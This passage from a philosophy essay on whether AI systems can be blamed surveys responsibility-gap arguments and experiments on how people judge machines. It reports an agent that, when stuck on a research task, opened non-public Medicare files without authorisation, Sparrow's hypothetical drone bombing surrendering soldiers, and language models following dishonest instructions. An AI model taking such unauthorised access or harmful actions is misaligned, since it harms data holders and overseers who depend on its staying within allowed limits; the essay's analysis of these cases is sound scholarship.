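She could reply that the friend has only learned about more behaviour, because he can't observe the man's motives on the way to the hospital either. But people use behaviour as evidence of motives. Similarly, a doctor who can't see an infection has to rely on the patient's temperature, but she wants to cure the infection, not just change the thermometer reading.

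Remorse seems to matter to people as well. In *But Was He Sorry?* (1998), Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells analysed interviews with jurors from South Carolina murder trials where the jury could impose a death sentence. Jurors who believed the defendant was sorry were more likely to favour life imprisonment. Some may have decided to spare him and then persuaded themselves he was sorry, so the interviews can't show how much remorse changed their votes. But if blame and punishment depended only on whether someone had followed the rules, jurors would have little reason to consider whether he was sorry.

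Gogoshin concedes that robots can't feel guilt or be forgiven, and that someone who blames a robot may get nothing back, which she calls a "blame vacuum". In her defence, she uses Smith's distinction between being responsible and being someone whom it is appropriate to blame actively. She adds that many people can't respond satisfyingly to blame either, such as some who are struggling with addiction or mental illness. For them and for robots, she proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that compensate victims and make amends on the wrongdoer's behalf. That could help the woman a great deal, but the institution would then be answering for the harm because the booking agent can't.

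Her threshold also excuses the wrong people. She says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that responsibility requires, even though others treat them as responsible. A surgeon who occasionally took bribes would then be responsible for them, but one who routinely took them for ten years might not be, even though most people would blame the second surgeon more.

It is still plausible that blame shapes behaviour and that this is one of its purposes. McGeer (2014) even reads Strawson as a consequentialist who defends blaming people partly by what it achieves. But people also resent those who can't learn from blame, as when someone discovers that a dead parent lied to her.

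### When nobody seems to be to blame

The woman might give up on blaming the software and look for a person instead. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame. A mechanical loom behaves predictably, so if it injures somebody, the fault usually lies with whoever failed to foresee or prevent the accident. But a machine that works unsupervised and keeps learning may do something that none of its designers or operators could have foreseen, even while working well overall. It would be unfair to blame them for what they couldn't foresee or prevent, and Matthias thought it made no sense to blame the machine.

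Johnson's point about risk is one reply, since somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. Defenders of the gap answer that refusing to use such machines could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The hospital may therefore have been right to buy the booking agent, but it could still have to answer for the results. A surgeon who rightly attempts a risky operation still owes the patient an explanation if it goes badly.

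Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He thought it could be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, just as it would be unfair to blame parents for what their children do after leaving home. In his view, the machine isn't responsible either, because others must be able to punish a responsible agent, and punishment involves suffering. He concluded that armies must not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

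Disconnecting or retraining the booking agent could serve other purposes of punishment, such as protecting people, but these measures are hard to tell apart from repair. A hospital that fixes a faulty lift isn't punishing it. Unlike repair, punishment condemns what someone did, and it normally takes away something they care about, such as money or freedom. Courts can fine a company because the people who own and run it want to keep the money, but the booking agent has no money and may not want anything.

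It is also unclear what a punishment would apply to. If a hundred hospitals run copies of the same model, deleting one copy leaves ninety-nine with the same harmful tendency. If engineers successfully retrain the model instead, the system that remains no longer has the tendency they were punishing. Prison can change a person's character too, but a prisoner can still remember the crime and regard it as his own.

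John Danaher added a psychological problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). He thinks people want to see someone punished for a serious harm. If machines cause more harm and nobody deserves the punishment, that wish will go unsatisfied. People might then punish scapegoats or lose confidence in the law. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, distinguish two kinds of scapegoating that Danaher discusses. People may blame the wrong target by mistake, or a company may encourage them to blame its robot instead of the company. Véliz had the same worry about calling algorithms moral agents.

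### Engineered values and mutual vulnerability

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that even if a robot had every capacity that moral agency requires, its history would excuse it from responsibility. They rely on Alfred Mele's theory of autonomy, which he illustrates with two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed herself. Beth is more relaxed, until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The two now have the same values and abilities, but Mele thinks Beth isn't autonomous when she acts on her new values, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control what she cares about. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot's designers deprive it of autonomy in a similar way.

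Courtenage's comparison with covert manipulation has the same difficulty. Beth had a life and values before she was brainwashed. A new model has no earlier self for training to override, so in that respect its training is more like an upbringing. Mele discussed a closer parallel in 2006. A goddess called Diana designs a zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is responsible for that act. Anyone who thinks he is will need another reason to excuse the robot.

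Hakli and Mäkelä also consider *hybrid agents*, which consist of people and machines working together. They think a hybrid agent can be responsible even when none of its parts is. The hospital, its managers and the booking agent might together be responsible for a pattern of postponements that no single manager chose or could have noticed.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think that the debate since Matthias has concentrated on the wrong conditions for responsibility. They argue that knowledge and control can't separate people from machines, because people often don't know why they acted and have less conscious control than they suppose. People can still be responsible because responsibility is partly a skill, more like mountain biking than a fixed trait such as lactose intolerance. They maintain it with help from others, including some feedback through blame and shame.

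They argue against Gogoshin that blame is supposed to develop better agents, who understand the reasons for what they do, and not just better behaviour. They think feedback from engineers can improve a machine's behaviour without giving it that understanding. They cite a comparison with an asteroid, which people could steer away from the Earth without making it responsible for its path. The comparison is less convincing for a language model, which can process an objection and change its decision because of what the objection says.

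Their main argument is about vulnerability. A patient is vulnerable to her doctor's mistakes. The doctor is vulnerable to the patient's anger and to her own shame, and may lose her reputation or job. The doctor's vulnerability also gives the patient duties, such as listening fairly to the doctor's explanation. Autonomous systems have no such vulnerability, and the people behind them are often too far away to feel it.

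Vallor and Vierkant compare three cases in which a wrong diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled:

- A doctor makes the diagnosis and can't say afterwards why she got it wrong. She is still the person who must answer for it.
- A patient uploads test results and receives a diagnosis from a program. A team checks samples of the program's work, but nobody on the team has any relationship with the patient, and it is unclear which of them should answer.
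- A doctor has invented and built the program and is the only person who uses it. She can't explain the mistake either, but she clearly has to answer for it.

These cases are good evidence that understanding the error isn't what makes someone answerable. They show less about control, because the cases differ in control as well as in the relationship to the patient. The inventor decided by herself to build the program and rely on it, while each member of the team had only a small say.

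Their example of an airline desk agent also suggests that control matters. Automated systems have cancelled a passenger's flight and will decide how to rebook him, and the desk agent can do almost nothing about it. She is exposed to his anger, but it is misplaced, so vulnerability isn't enough without some power over the outcome. Vulnerability may not be strictly necessary either. A shameless surgeon on the day before his retirement has little to fear from his patients, but they can still demand that he answer for what he did.

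Even so, the woman has suffered because of the booking agent, and nothing she says can hurt it. This difference in vulnerability explains much of why blaming the agent is unsatisfying. The hospital could address part of the problem by naming a manager who must meet the patients and has the power to restore their bookings. Otherwise, responsibility can get lost among many people, which Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge is an old problem in large organisations. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further and argues that the supposed AI responsibility gap is just this problem or a problem about collective agency.

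### How people judge machines

Many people blame machines when researchers ask, though philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people would find this absurd. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, told participants about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless someone switched it to a side track, where it would kill one. The decision fell to a repairman for some participants and to a repair robot for others. In two online experiments with 316 people in total, participants blamed the man more for switching the train than for doing nothing. They expected switching more of the robot than of the man, and blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. Participants therefore seemed to hold the robot to a different norm, rather than simply being stricter or more lenient with machines.

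When researchers ask people to rate how much blame a machine deserves, they assume that the question makes sense to those people, which can make them look more willing to blame machines than they are. Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz therefore examined in *AI in the Sky* (2019) whether participants were comfortable judging a machine morally at all. In a dilemma about a missile strike, 72% were comfortable judging an artificial intelligence, but only 51% were comfortable judging an autonomous drone.

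Kneer and Christen based an experiment on Sparrow's example. Their 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They rated each party's moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

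People held the human pilot more responsible than the machine, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The machine's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale overall, though not clearly so in Japan. People held the general more responsible when he had sent a machine than when he had sent a human, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. As a result, the average rating for the general and the pilot together was about the same whether the pilot was a human or a machine.

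Kneer and Christen say at one point that participants partly excused the general when he worked with a machine, but their results show the opposite. Participants did hold him less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. The experiment doesn't show whether blaming the machine protects its makers, because Kneer and Christen didn't ask participants about the manufacturer or the programmers. They also used only one story, and telling people that a system makes its own decisions may encourage them to think of it as responsible.

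For their book *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues asked Americans to judge more than eighty scenarios, with different groups judging the same act by a person or by a machine. In one scenario, a politician or an algorithm responds to an approaching tsunami. Either could save half the town for certain, but tries to save everyone, with a 50% chance of success, and everyone dies. People judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician, whom they seemed to give some credit for trying. The researchers concluded from the full set of scenarios that people judge humans largely by their intentions and machines largely by outcomes.

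This helps explain what is wrong with Gogoshin's claim. People do seem to judge by performance often, but this is more typical of how they judge machines than of how they judge one another. A robot that met that standard could still fall short of the one people apply to human beings.

Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha distinguished several kinds of responsibility in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), using two experiments about bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they assigned humans more forward-looking responsibility, such as a duty to make sure that things go well.

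*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), by Lima and other colleagues, reports two studies of attitudes to punishment with 3,559 people. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't attribute mental states to the agents. They also doubted that punishment would deter them or achieve retribution. This supports Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish someone when a machine does harm, and it suggests that punishing the machine wouldn't satisfy them.

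Whether people use machines to escape blame is a separate question. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Till Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task to a machine avoided more punishment than those who delegated it to a person. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate to machines. Participants earned more money for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16% were when they could instead give a machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. In another study, participants wrote instructions for language models or for other people, and the models were much more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The researchers measured cheating,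 not blame, but people may find it easier to cheat when they don't have to tell the lie themselves.

These experiments show that a hospital can't count on its patients to direct their anger at the right target, but they can't show that a machine deserves blame, just as the trials of pigs couldn't show that a pig did.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent in an internal training and evaluation environment was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When it had trouble getting the information, it opened non-public files without authorisation on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw any patient's records.

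OpenAI was slow to tell anyone about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

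On 6 October a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon began with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had delayed speaking to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. When the committee asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, he replied, "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation", and said they had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he then called this inadequate.

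Kwon gave motivating reasons and admitted that they didn't justify what the company had done. His "I think" suggests that some were other people's. He could still answer for the company because it had sent him to speak for it and could act on what he said. He told the committee that OpenAI would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident, and that the week before, it had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. Notification had improved, but the agents were evidently still getting into systems they shouldn't.

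He said much less about the agent's reasons. He told the committee that the breach was accidental and should not have happened. He was denying that anyone at OpenAI intended it, but he didn't explain what, if anything, the agent saw as a reason to open the files.

Asking the agent might have helped with that. It could have said whether it had registered that the files were private and whether it had assumed its task overrode that. Investigators could have compared its reply with the log and with any reasoning it wrote at the time. They could also have rerun the task in a closed copy of the environment, told the agent clearly that the files were off limits, and seen whether it stopped. The rerun would have been better evidence than the reply, because a model questioned in October would probably have been reconstructing its reasons from the log.

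But the agent couldn't have answered the committee's main complaint, because people at OpenAI decided when to tell Australia and whom to tell, and only they could promise to do it differently. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon had to listen to such criticism, and his company had something to lose from it. Vallor and Vierkant think a machine lacks this exposure. Altman's absence reduced it.

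In November the Australian government published a review of the breach. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the government proposed a new criminal offence for companies that develop a model that engages in harmful activity and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A court could convict a company without deciding whether the model was to blame, but not if the company had taken every reasonable step and its model did harm anyway, which is the situation Matthias described.
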